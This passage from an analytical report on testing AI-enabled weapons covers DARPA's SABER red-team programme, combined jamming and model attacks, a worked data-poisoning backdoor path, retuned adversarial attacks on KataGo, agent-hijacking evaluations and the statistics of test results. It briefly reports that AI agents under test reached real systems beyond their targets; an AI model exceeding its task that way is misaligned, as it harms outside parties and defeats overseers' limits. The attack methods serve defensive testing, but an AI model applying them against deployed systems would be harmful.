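U is the share of engagements that end in a wrong strike, e is the model's error rate, s is the share of errors the supervisor tries to stop, and a is the share of stop orders that arrive in time. Complete jamming reduces a to zero, so U equals e. A tester who knew that the weapon continues without its link could therefore predict the 40 per cent by testing the model alone.

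The effect of partial jamming is harder to predict. If half of the supervisor's orders arrive in time and s stays at 0.90, U is 0.40 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.5), or 22 per cent. But s, the share of the model's errors she catches, may change too. Interference might blur the picture she is judging, or she might realise something is wrong and become more careful. Only a joint test, in which she watches the attacked model over the disrupted link, can measure s under those conditions.

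That test needs to include all four enemy options in the table, including doing nothing. The supervisors should not know which runs contain an attack. Testers should record what the model selected, when the supervisor tried to stop it and when the order arrived. If they count only the strikes, they can't tell a robust model from a weak one with an alert supervisor. The difference matters because jamming can prevent the supervisor from intervening.

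If the weapon aborts when it loses its link, jamming prevents wrong strikes altogether. Adding the separate effects would now predict a wrong-strike rate of 3.5 per cent for the combined attack, but the actual rate is zero. An enemy who wants to protect his tanks needs only the jammer, since no mission succeeds while it is on. If he wants the weapon to hit civilians, he has to leave the radio alone and attack only the model, which produces a wrong-strike rate of 4 per cent.

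The zeros in the table are also correct only if the weapon always detects the jamming and breaks off in time. If it fails in one jammed engagement out of ten, the combined attack produces wrong strikes in 4 per cent of engagements (0.10 × 40), the same rate as the attack on the model alone. The lost-link tests therefore need to include runs in which the red team has already fooled the model.

### Attack paths that cross from one layer to the other

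In a briefing for potential bidders on SABER, DARPA showed how an enemy might respond to drones that use AI to continue their missions when jammed. The enemy would first cut off the human's control electronically, then manipulate the sensors' input so that the AI goes where the enemy wants.

An enemy can also attack the two layers weeks apart, using an attack on communications as one step in an attack on the model. DARPA identified eight places where an enemy could interfere with an AI-enabled drone, five while developers are collecting data and training the model and three once the model is in use. Two of the eight are data links, one from the sensors to the data store and the other to the finished model.

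Suppose an intruder wants to plant the orange-stripe backdoor in the example drone's detector. He breaks into the network that holds the training pictures, plants false examples that survive the engineers' cleaning, waits for a technician to load the retrained model, and then paints the stripe. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each step works, given that the earlier ones did, then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

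With invented values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, he succeeds about 8 per cent of the time.

Separate teams would probably get some of these values wrong. Machine-learning researchers who start with full control of the data might plant 5,000 false pictures, while an intruder who has to stay hidden might manage 50, so the researchers' estimate of p₂ would be too high. A cyber team that stops once it reaches the data would measure p₁ correctly but might report a leak of training pictures without discovering that the leak could keep the weapon from recognizing certain vehicles. One team has to follow the whole path to get the right values and see the final effect.

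DARPA told bidders in March 2025 that no work had yet combined physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks into the sequences that red teams would need in the field. It also said the Pentagon had no suitable tools, no testing ground for combined attacks and no rules for certifying a team to carry them out.

### How SABER works

DARPA designed SABER to fill some of these gaps in 24 months. It chose ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years, and divided the work among three technical teams, which DARPA set out in its invitation to bidders:

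- **Technical Team 1** consists of contractors. Several develop attack techniques, and one combines these into a toolkit.
- **Technical Team 2** supplies the vehicle and the drone, which already exist, and supports the experiments. It is the blue team, whose systems come under attack.
- **Technical Team 3** is a government team that can draw on national laboratories and research centres. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools, and measures the results.

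Technical Team 3 therefore helps evaluate its own work. DARPA's score for the programme measures how effective the red team is, and members of that team calculate it. An outside evaluator would have less reason to overstate the attacks' success or overlook a run that went badly.

SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain toward a goal while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. Bastian, SABER's manager, told SIGNAL Media that such vehicles could resupply troops and evacuate casualties, but that the Army needs to know it can trust them before deploying them alongside soldiers. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions while the red team tries to make them fail.

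Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The government team uses only existing methods in the first experiment, to set a baseline, then adds the contractors' tools in the other three. The exercises also include a working version of the system that retrains the models, so the red team can attack the data and the software as well as the machine in the field.

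DARPA said it would not give the red team database credentials or model weights before an attack, or install backdoors in the sensors. The red team therefore has to gain access on its own, so a single test covers steps that separate teams would test in isolation. To poison a model, for example, the red team must first reach the data or alter what the sensors record.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) appears to conflict with this rule. It says experiments will cover four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box (the team can query a system but not see inside it) and hidden-box. White-box access normally includes the model's weights. DARPA did not explain how it would reconcile the two statements, though it could release more information between runs.

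Varying the red team's access would show how much protection the Pentagon gets from keeping the design secret, and how much it would lose if an enemy captured a vehicle. If the team slowed the vehicle by half with white-box access but by only a tenth with hidden-box access, the difference would be the protection that secrecy provides.

DARPA also plans to vary how easy the attacks are to notice, and requires the red team to consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle will probably have optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The bidding documents mention only optical and thermal cameras for the drone, so the second exercise may reveal little about false satellite signals.

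DARPA wants to find out whether a red team with the new tools can assess these systems more effectively than one without them. The published design can only partly answer this. The same red team will know the vehicle much better in month nine than in month one, and could improve even with its old tools. DARPA also said the ground experiments would take place in increasingly difficult environments, so the terrain might slow the vehicle down. To separate these causes, testers would need to run the vehicle over the same ground without an attack, and give a second team the same practice but only the old tools.

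DARPA expects the methods to carry over to other weapons because the two machines are so different. One follows fairly predictable paths on the ground, and the other can approach from any direction. A method that works on both is worth testing on a third system, but two machines are too few to show that it will work on the example drone.

### What SABER leaves out

The red team may attack software and communication pathways if the purpose is to affect the AI. When a bidder asked whether attacks on the blue team's communication system were of interest, DARPA answered that cyber-attacks on the team's command-and-control nodes were not. Similarly, the bidding documents allow the red team to alter a model's weights to make a vehicle steer badly, but not to take over the steering directly.

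On the example drone, these rules would let the team corrupt the pictures on their way to the detector. They would probably not let the team break into the control station and move the boundary on the map, although that could cause just as much harm. The restriction keeps SABER from becoming another conventional cyber test, but a weapon could do well in SABER and still be easy to misuse through its control station.

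It is less clear how SABER would treat the supervisor in the invented example. DARPA told bidders that effectiveness would depend on degrading both the system and "decisions made by a human on-the-loop", so a supervisor may take part. But the main published measures are the vehicle's speed and the drone's mission success, and neither shows how often a supervisor noticed an error or whether her order arrived in time. Jamming that only cuts the operator's link would be a conventional electronic attack, which DARPA excludes as an end in itself.

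The programme also excludes improving the defence, so someone else will have to repair the faults and test the repairs. The red team will share feedback with the blue team, but DARPA ruled out back-and-forth between them during the tests. If the blue team kept changing its system, it would be harder to compare the red team's tools from one experiment to the next. But soldiers who find that panels fool their drone will change their tactics or settings, and the red team won't learn whether its attack still works after those changes.

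DARPA also told bidders to assume that the machines operate independently, although it left open the possibility of swarm experiments. That assumption leaves out an important joint attack on models and communications. If drones share their detections, an enemy could fool one detector into sending a false target to all of them, and could jam the network to prevent the others from correcting it.

Even some attacks that the rules allow may not be completed during an exercise. A bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain its model on poisoned data. DARPA gave no guarantee, but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. If nobody retrains the model during the exercise, the red team can show that it reached the data, but not how the poisoned model would behave in the field.

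### Where the programme stands

SABER started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a kickoff in early November 2025, but its contract with the defence company BAE Systems is dated 1 February 2026. The contract is worth $3,888,370, and HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists its length as two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE would develop physical, cyber, electronic-warfare and adversarial-AI techniques, and that more contracts might follow.

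A public listing shows another SABER award on the same date, for about $4.7 million, but does not name the winner. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. It expects its approach to find weaknesses that might otherwise go unnoticed until deployment, but it had no test results to support this.

If DARPA counts February 2026 as month one, its original schedule would put the ground-vehicle experiments in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. DARPA has not published the actual dates, so it is uncertain whether any experiments have taken place.

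No results from SABER appear to be public, so it provides no public evidence of how often joint attacks succeed. Many results may stay secret, because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. For now, SABER is evidence that the Pentagon considers joint testing necessary and lacks an established way to do it.

The ground vehicle may come from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. A bidder's question named RACER as the system under test, and DARPA answered without correcting this. Daigle (2026) says in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER produced software that can drive any vehicle with suitable sensors, without satellite positioning or a pre-mapped route. Jamming satellite signals might therefore have little effect on the vehicle, while a flaw in the software's perception could affect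 every vehicle that uses it.

A demonstration at Fort Knox in October 2026 shows how closely such vehicles can resemble the invented weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four RACER vehicles, three of them carrying drones, that searched for simulated enemies as a team. The vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but an operator had to approve any attack. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image of what the robot had seen, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*.

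Cropping might remove the surroundings that would reveal a false detection, such as a school next to a supposed military lorry. Jamming, by contrast, should prevent an attack because these vehicles need approval to fire. That protection would weaken if a commander later allowed them to fire after losing contact.

The published accounts describe a demonstration in which the four vehicles worked as a team and no enemy interfered with the cameras or the radio. DARPA instructed SABER's bidders not to assume that vehicles would work as a team. Another test, with serving soldiers, is due in December. A red team could use such a test to measure how often operators approve a false target from a cropped picture, and how much better they do with a wider view.

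### What the ARTE score measures

DARPA measures SABER's progress with a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

DARPA defines P as the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If the ground vehicle averages 10 metres per second normally and 8 under attack, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each term matters in a particular operation. Because the sum is in the denominator, the score rises when an attack reduces the vehicle's performance further, takes less time or costs less.

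Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack with P = 0.8 and T = C = 0.6 scores

1 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 1.43

If the red team finds a way to mount the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, T and C fall to 0.3 and the score rises to

1 / (0.40 + 0.075 + 0.075) = 1.82

The score has improved by 27 per cent, although the attack does no more harm to the vehicle. That gain would exceed DARPA's target for the third experiment in each exercise, which is 20 per cent over the baseline. The targets for the second and fourth are 10 and 40 per cent.

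It is reasonable to count time and cost, because an attack that takes a laboratory six months is of little use to a front-line unit. But very different attacks can earn the same score:

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| Same harm, half the time and cost | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.82 |
| Vehicle slowed to 40% of normal speed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
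| Vehicle stopped, at the highest time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Doing nothing gets the same score as stopping the vehicle completely at the highest time and cost. DARPA can avoid this by setting a minimum level of harm or by choosing a suitable way to convert time and cost to the common scale. It planned to choose that conversion after the baseline experiment in each exercise. The weights may also differ between exercises, so a score of 2 for the vehicle may not mean the same as a score of 2 for the drone. Readers of a published score will therefore need P, T and C separately.

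For the drone, DARPA's briefing lists the mission failure rate as the numerator of P and the success rate as the denominator. On that reading, P rises as the attack causes more failures, so a better attack gets a worse score. The definition in the bidding documents avoids this problem. Under that definition, P is 0.5 if an attack reduces the drone's success rate from 90 to 45 per cent.

DARPA also calls the inverse of the score, 1/ARTE, a "proxy measure for operational security risk". But in the example above, 1/ARTE falls from 0.70 to 0.55 when the attack becomes quicker and cheaper. An easier attack should mean more risk, so ARTE itself would be the more natural proxy.

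Neither version counts unintended engagements. A strike drone might normally hit the right target in 95 of 100 engagements. If an attack blinds its detector so that it never fires, P is 0 and, with T and C at 0.6, the score is 3.33. If another attack makes it hit the right target 60 times and a wrong one 40 times, P is 60/95, or 0.63, and the score is 1.62 with the same T and C. The attack that harmlessly stops the drone from firing therefore scores about twice as high as the one that could kill civilians.

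The ground vehicle's measure has a similar gap. If an attack stops the vehicle from recognising a soldier lying in the grass, the vehicle may drive over him without slowing down. P would then stay at 1, as if the attack had failed.

ARTE can help DARPA compare attack tools, but a programme that used it to judge the example drone would need a separate count of wrong strikes for each combination of jamming and attack on the model. The programme should not include that count in the weighted sum, where savings in time and money could hide a change in the number of people the drone might kill.

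## Repeating the tests as the system changes

Retraining every two weeks would give the ground vehicle in SABER's first exercise about 20 versions of its model over nine months. DARPA scheduled field experiments for the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team would test only four of those versions. Engineers would produce about six versions between the second and third experiments, and a weakness that appeared early in month seven could go unnoticed until the end of month nine.

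Field tests would be too slow to repeat for every version, so the programme needs quicker tests for most of them. If each field test took a week to run and another week to analyse, the results for one version would arrive just as engineers replaced it with the next.

### A schedule for the example drone

The Department of Defense requires operational testing to keep pace with model development and tells testers to automate as much as possible, but it sets no interval for repeating the tests. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that experts have not agreed on how often to re-evaluate a model in service and urges the department to study intervals based on risk.

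Here is one possible schedule for the example drone, assuming that engineers retrain the detector every two weeks and release every fourth version to soldiers.

| When | Test | What the red team attacks | Tests in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version | Automated attacks, overnight | The model and command software, on ordinary computers | 20 |
| Every release | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, three days | The drone's own computer and radio | 5 |
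| After a major change | Field test, one week | The whole drone, with its operators | About 4 |

The overnight test begins with attacks that worked on earlier versions. The test software then searches for attacks on the new version for a fixed amount of computing time, and also sends the command software forged, altered and outdated orders. In the morning, testers review every attack that succeeded and compare the results with those for the previous version.

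In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the drone's real computer and radio to a simulator that supplies artificial pictures, satellite signals and orders, so the computer runs as it would in flight. The test can reveal faults that don't appear on an ordinary computer, such as a compressed detector that gives different answers or an abort order that arrives while the processor is busy. It can't show how sunlight falls on a painted roof, so the programme still needs field tests.

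Soldiers' own flights can supply more evidence. Davidovic and Regan's *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* recommends "shadow testing", in which a system decides what it would do but cannot act on the decision. A drone flying with version 12 could run version 13 in the background and record every vehicle for which their decisions differ. This tests the new version on real scenery at little cost, but it reveals vulnerabilities to attack only if an enemy attacks during the flight.

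### What should trigger a new test

A calendar is not enough, because an important change may come just after a scheduled test. Davidovic and Regan argue for "modular" testing, with clear rules about which changes require a partial retest and which require starting again. For the example drone, the rules might be:

| Change | Tests to repeat, at least |
|---|---|
| New weights | Attacks tuned to the new model, and a comparison of the laboratory and drone versions |
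| New sensor | Disguises in the field, and attacks on the sensor's connection to the computer |
| New radio firmware | Jamming, forged and delayed orders, and lost-link behaviour |
| New mission | A review of the threat model and pass mark, then any tests that the review changes |
| New region | Attacks with local vehicles, terrain, weather and radio interference |
| New enemy countermeasure | A copy of the countermeasure, then the red team's improvements on it |

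Unlike the others, the last trigger involves no change to the drone, so someone has to collect reports from the front and pass them to the testers. The Department of Defense requires a plan for monitoring changes in the environment as well as the design, and criteria for testing after the weapon enters service.

A partial retest can miss how a change in one part of the system affects another. In the earlier example of partial jamming, 22 per cent of engagements ended in a wrong strike. If a new detector halves the model's error rate to 0.20, the formula U = e × (1 − s × a) gives a wrong-strike rate of 11 per cent. But the supervisor may find the remaining errors harder to recognise. If s, the share she tries to stop, falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the rate is 15 per cent. The programme therefore needs to repeat at least some runs with a supervisor, even though only the detector has changed.

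Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by half a percentage point, none may look large enough to trigger a field test, but together they raise it by five points. Testers should compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through a full test.

Some systems have no clear versions because they keep learning during use. Davidovic and Regan point out that each update to such a model may in effect create a new weapon. The simplest solution for the example drone is to keep the weights fixed in flight and let engineers retrain the detector afterwards.

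### Replayed and retuned attacks

Replaying old attacks on a new version is useful because updates can undo earlier gains. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a computer-vision model can become more robust on average while failing against attacks that its predecessor resisted. For example, a detector that resisted 80 of 100 stored attacks might resist 85 after an update because it now stops 15 that used to work but no longer stops 10 that it used to resist. An enemy who knows one of those 10 can now use it. Testers should therefore report the overall rate and list the attacks that have started to work.

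A replay is much less useful as evidence that the new version is safe. The stored attacks are only a small part of what the enemy could try, so the error rate under them can't exceed R_adv and may be far below it. A high error rate in a replay therefore means that R_adv is high too, but a low one may mean only that the old attacks no longer work on the new version.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows how large this effect can be in software that detects malicious files. Attacks that changed 10 bytes of a file succeeded 90 per cent of the time against the model they were designed for. Attacks designed on one copy of the model succeeded only 35 per cent of the time against another copy, which differed because of randomness in training. A tester who replayed the old attacks would have concluded that retraining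 had greatly improved the model, although nobody had strengthened it.

The same research suggests how to make stored attacks last longer. Attacks designed to beat several copies at once succeeded against an unseen copy almost as often as a direct attack did. The example drone's red team could train several detectors on the same pictures and keep the attacks that defeat them all.

How long an attack remains a fair test also depends on the kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on image classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other models when they were optimised on the raw picture. Attacks optimised on a model's internal layers failed even on models with an identical architecture. A printed panel may therefore remain a fair test for several versions, while an attack on the detector's internal signals may be obsolete after one.

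### A defence that beat only the old attack

The clearest measured case comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had found a "cyclic" attack, in which the attacker captures a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid it.

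From December 2022, KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the program's training. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but after researchers retuned it against that program, it won 92 per cent of games. The retuning took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence, and the new attack was only a slight variant of the old one.

The contest continued through several versions. The attacker's results depend partly on how much KataGo searches before each move, and in the last row it searched 16 times as much as in the others.

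| Version of KataGo | Attack | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retuned for this version | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retuned again | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retuned again | 56% |

The defence made KataGo harder to beat, but a tester who only replayed the original attack would have concluded that the developer had solved the problem in the first round.

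A second case involves AI agents that use tools such as email. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads could hijack it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest known attack succeeding 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and British testers then designed new attacks for the updated model. The best succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the testers had not used to design it.

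Neither case involved a weapon, and in both the attackers could try out their attacks on the target while developing them. An intelligence service with a captured drone could do the same, but a front-line unit mostly could not. Retuned attacks are therefore the right test for the better-informed enemy, while replaying old attacks shows roughly what the front-line unit could do with last year's panels.

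Old versions of the drone also need testing against new attacks. The Department of Defense wants testers to support going back to an earlier version if a new one misbehaves. But Tseng and colleagues found that their later attackers generally beat earlier versions of the program as well, so a fallback that was safe in March may be easy to defeat by September. The overnight test should include the fallback and any other version soldiers still use.

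### Training to beat the red team

Stored attacks, like a hidden test set, become less useful with reuse. Once developers have trained on all of them, a good score on the next replay is weak evidence that the drone has become safer.

Tseng and colleagues tested how well repeated training could protect the Go program. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved program. The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games against the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker that had never played the program's intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program. The new attacker won 81 per cent of games, although it did less well when the program searched further ahead.

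The gap between those figures is a useful measure of overfitting to the red team:

gap = success rate of withheld attacks − success rate of known attacks

For a fair comparison, the two sets of attacks should succeed about equally often before training. Suppose both initially defeat the example drone's detector 40 per cent of the time. After training, the known attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time and the withheld ones 35 per cent. The developers would report that the success rate fell by 35 percentage points, but an enemy using new attacks would see it fall by only five.

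Testers should withhold two kinds of attack from developers. Variants of a known attack show whether the developers have repaired the underlying weakness. If the developers have trained the system on orange panels, for example, the testers might withhold panels of other colours and shapes. Attacks based on a different idea, such as smoke or a hay cart, show whether another weakness remains. KataGo had both problems: it still lost to new versions of the cyclic attack, and in a separate attack it gave away two stones for no good reason and lost 91 per cent of games.

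The Department of Defense already requires programmes to appoint a "trusted agent", who helps maintain the test data and withhold some of it from the developers. The same person could look after the withheld attacks. Once soldiers are using the drone, however, each withheld attack that works is a weakness that nobody is repairing, and keeping a serious one secret just to preserve a good test would be hard to justify. The testers should tell the developers about it and find a replacement, which makes new attacks a regular expense.

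Changing the testers also helps, since a team that has worked on the drone for two years tends to reuse ideas that have worked before. A public contest run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much a large group of newcomers can find. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading AI models in three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times and kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end. They hijacked every model at least once, although only 0.5 per cent of attempts on the most robust model succeeded.

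A weapon programme can't invite the public to attack its drone, and each attempt in the contest cost far less than a flight. The programme could still replace half the red team every six months, so that newcomers bring different ideas while the others remember how the drone works. For the stored attacks, it should favour those that beat the most robust version. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which analyses the same contest, reports that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, and that the reverse was less likely.

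### Automated attackers

Testing 20 versions overnight requires software that can choose and carry out attacks with little help. DARPA wants SABER to lead to an agent that does part of this. Testers would describe the system to it, including the sensors, data pipeline and models, and it would recommend attack techniques and tools. Results from each experiment would improve later recommendations. When asked whether the capability should outlast the programme, DARPA (2025) replied that a scalable toolkit was one of SABER's main products.

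An agent that learns from past successes could repeat the red team's habits. If printed panels worked on the first five versions, it may keep recommending them while nobody tries smoke. Testers can reduce this risk by reserving perhaps a fifth of the attempts for techniques the agent ranks low.

The number of attempts also affects the result. When CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The 80 per cent rate suggests that some tasks remained difficult despite repeated attempts. An overnight test should therefore repeat each attack and report the results for each one separately.

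Automated attackers have become much better at breaking into networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents: a company network that takes 32 steps to defeat and an industrial control system that takes seven. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose steadily as testers allowed more computing, with no sign of levelling off. A report that an automated attacker failed therefore means little unless it states how much computing the attacker was allowed.

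In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of 10 attempts. It also completed the other network in three of 10, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of 10. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the agents started with access, so these results do not show that an agent could break into a guarded control station from outside.

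AISI has also used models to test its own systems. One model found that an ordinary user of AISI's research computers could reach other people's work and data by combining five steps. AISI says the model use cost less than £150 and that its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. At that price, a programme could search the example drone's control station for similar paths after every software change.

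These tools can also endanger people outside the test. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their intended targets. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that testers should have to justify any internet access, monitor agents in real time and limit in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its task. On a weapons range, this means physically separating the test network from the supplier's build system and from drones in service. The range should also use its own keys, so that an order or update created in a test cannot work on an armed drone. A person outside the test network should be able to cut the power.

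### How quickly a pass grows old

Enemies can use the same improvements, so a test result loses value even if nobody changes the drone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the length after t months would be

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/4.7)

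where L₀ is the length on the day of the test. After nine months it would be almost four times as long. An agent that failed to break into the control station in January might therefore have a successor in October that could complete a much longer attack.

The estimate is uncertain. As recently as the previous November, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, and its two newest results were well above both trends. It also had few long tasks to measure. The figures apply to attacks on software and networks, and nobody appears to have measured a similar trend for attacks using painted panels or jammers. A programme should therefore set different expiry dates for different kinds of evidence.

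Network tests could be repeated according to how soon an enemy is likely to have models as good as the red team's. AISI found that an openly available model trailed the leading ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with six to 10 months for open models released in 2025 up to September. If the red team uses the best model available, an enemy who depends on open models may need at least four months to catch up, so a network test might need repeating after four months. This lag offers no protection against an intelligence service with access to the best models.

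### What frequent testing costs

The most obvious demand of repeated testing is range time. The example schedule uses about four weeks of it in nine months, while a one-week field test of every version would take 20 weeks. Preparation also takes time. AFCEA, which publishes SIGNAL Media, reports that SABER set aside four months for planning before its first nine-month exercise.

People with security clearances may be scarcer still. If 12 of them spend a week on each field test and another week analysing it, 20 tests would take 480 person-weeks. The same 12 people can work only 468 person-weeks in nine months, even if they take no holidays. DARPA expects that researchers could do much of SABER's work between field events without classified information. A weapon programme could likewise let uncleared specialists develop attacks on a public detector, then have a smaller cleared team adapt those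 attacks to the real one.

Money also limits the choice. Kitware's $4 million contract covers only one company's share of the work on SABER's two machines. The FAS memo proposes adding $10 million to a $10 million Pentagon budget for AI testing and research, partly to recruit technical staff.

Delay can lead to deaths as well as higher costs. If the enemy has found a panel that hides its vehicles, soldiers need the improved detector quickly, but they have to use the old one until testing ends. In the example schedule, overnight and hardware tests would take four or five days. A field test and its analysis would add two weeks, and the enemy might have changed the panel by then.

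A more serious objection is that frequent light tests may displace rare thorough ones. A manager with 20 good overnight results may find it easy to cancel an expensive week on the range. Yet software that alters pictures would never have found the Marines' cardboard box trick. The programme could end up knowing less about how the drone fails, despite producing more reports.

Whether many light tests can make up for a thorough one depends on how much they differ. Suppose each overnight test has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, and a field test has an 80 per cent chance. If the 20 overnight tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds the fault is

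1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ = 0.88

which is better than the field test. But if the software repeats the same attacks every night, and the updates don't affect the fault, the last 19 tests add almost nothing and the chance stays near 10 per cent. Retuned attacks and new techniques move the programme towards the higher figure. They still can't find a fault that appears only when a real operator flies the drone in bad light.

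The best reply to the objection is that light tests can make field tests more productive, because engineers fix the simple faults first and the red team spends its week on the range looking for others. This works only if managers can't replace field tests with light ones. The programme should therefore reserve the range weeks and their budget at the start, and passing an overnight test should never extend the expiry date of a field test result.

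## What the results show about reliability under attack

After nine months of repeated tests, the example drone's programme might report that a forged order made the drone attack, that painted panels defeated the detector in 12 of 200 passes, and that every attack on the radio network failed.

If someone has checked that the forged order really worked, that one success proves that a weakness exists, even if later attempts fail. Based on the 200 passes, a known attack works an estimated 6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 10 per cent). The failed attacks on the network, however many there were, can't prove that it resists attack in general, because an enemy may try something else.

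A commander would most like to know how well a system resists attacks in general, and statistics can show how far test results fall short of establishing this. The experiments described here used image models in laboratories and ordinary software, so they illustrate the reasoning but do not measure any weapon's reliability.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of succeeding in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The value of p at which that likelihood falls to 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound:

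p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an attack fails in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n when n is more than about 30. If the true rate were above the bound, n straight failures would occur less than one time in 20. A team that stops after 30 failed attempts therefore can't rule out, at that confidence level, an attack that works almost one time in ten.

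To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials with no successful attacks, 473 with one or 628 with two. They must also choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one success, a detector that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time will pass about 7.6 per cent of such tests, instead of the intended 5. Repeatedly extending the test after disappointing results raises that figure further.

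The trials also have to be independent. If the drone makes 300 passes in 30 flights, the ten passes in each flight share the same light, weather and vehicle. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of passes per flight and ρ is the correlation between passes in the same flight. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 passes are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 1 per cent to more than 5. Testers could get much stronger evidence from 300 passes by spreading them over more days and places.

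### The enemy chooses the attack

Even a correct bound applies only to the mixture of attacks that the red team used. Let q(a) be the share of trials in which the team uses attack a, and p(a) the success rate of that attack. Then

rate in the test = Σ q(a) p(a)

rate for an enemy who knows the best attack = max p(a)

Suppose there are 100 panel designs, of which one always works and 99 never do. A team that picks designs at random for 30 trials will miss the working one 74 per cent of the time. It can then truthfully report that the average success rate is below 9.5 per cent, since the true average is 1 per cent, but an enemy who discovers the working design will use it on every vehicle.

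Real defences show a similar gap between average and worst cases. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared defences against patches that hide people from a detector. They measured average precision, a summary of detection quality, across many attacks and against the most damaging one. These are some of their results for one detector, CenterNet, which scored 14.7 per cent under attack without a defence:

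| Defence | Average over the attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 71.0% | 62.7% |
| PAD | 69.0% | 41.0% |
| Zmask | 45.5% | 18.8% |

NutNet and PAD perform almost equally on average, but differ by more than 20 points against the worst patch. A programme that reported only averages might choose PAD because it was cheaper or easier to install, and the enemy would benefit. PAD would also be too slow for the example drone, since it took about 30 seconds to process each picture.

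The last column still gives only the worst result among the patches that the researchers tried. An enemy might find a better one.

Testers can get closer to the worst case by reporting each kind of attack separately, but this takes many trials. Bounding the success rate of 20 kinds of attack at 5 per cent each takes 59 clean trials per kind, or 1,180 in all. Each bound also has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 20 may well be wrong. It usually makes more sense to spend a few trials on each kind of attack, then concentrate on improving the most promising ones. This is a better way to find weaknesses, but it gives a worse estimate of the average because the team no longer samples evenly.

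### What finding nothing is worth

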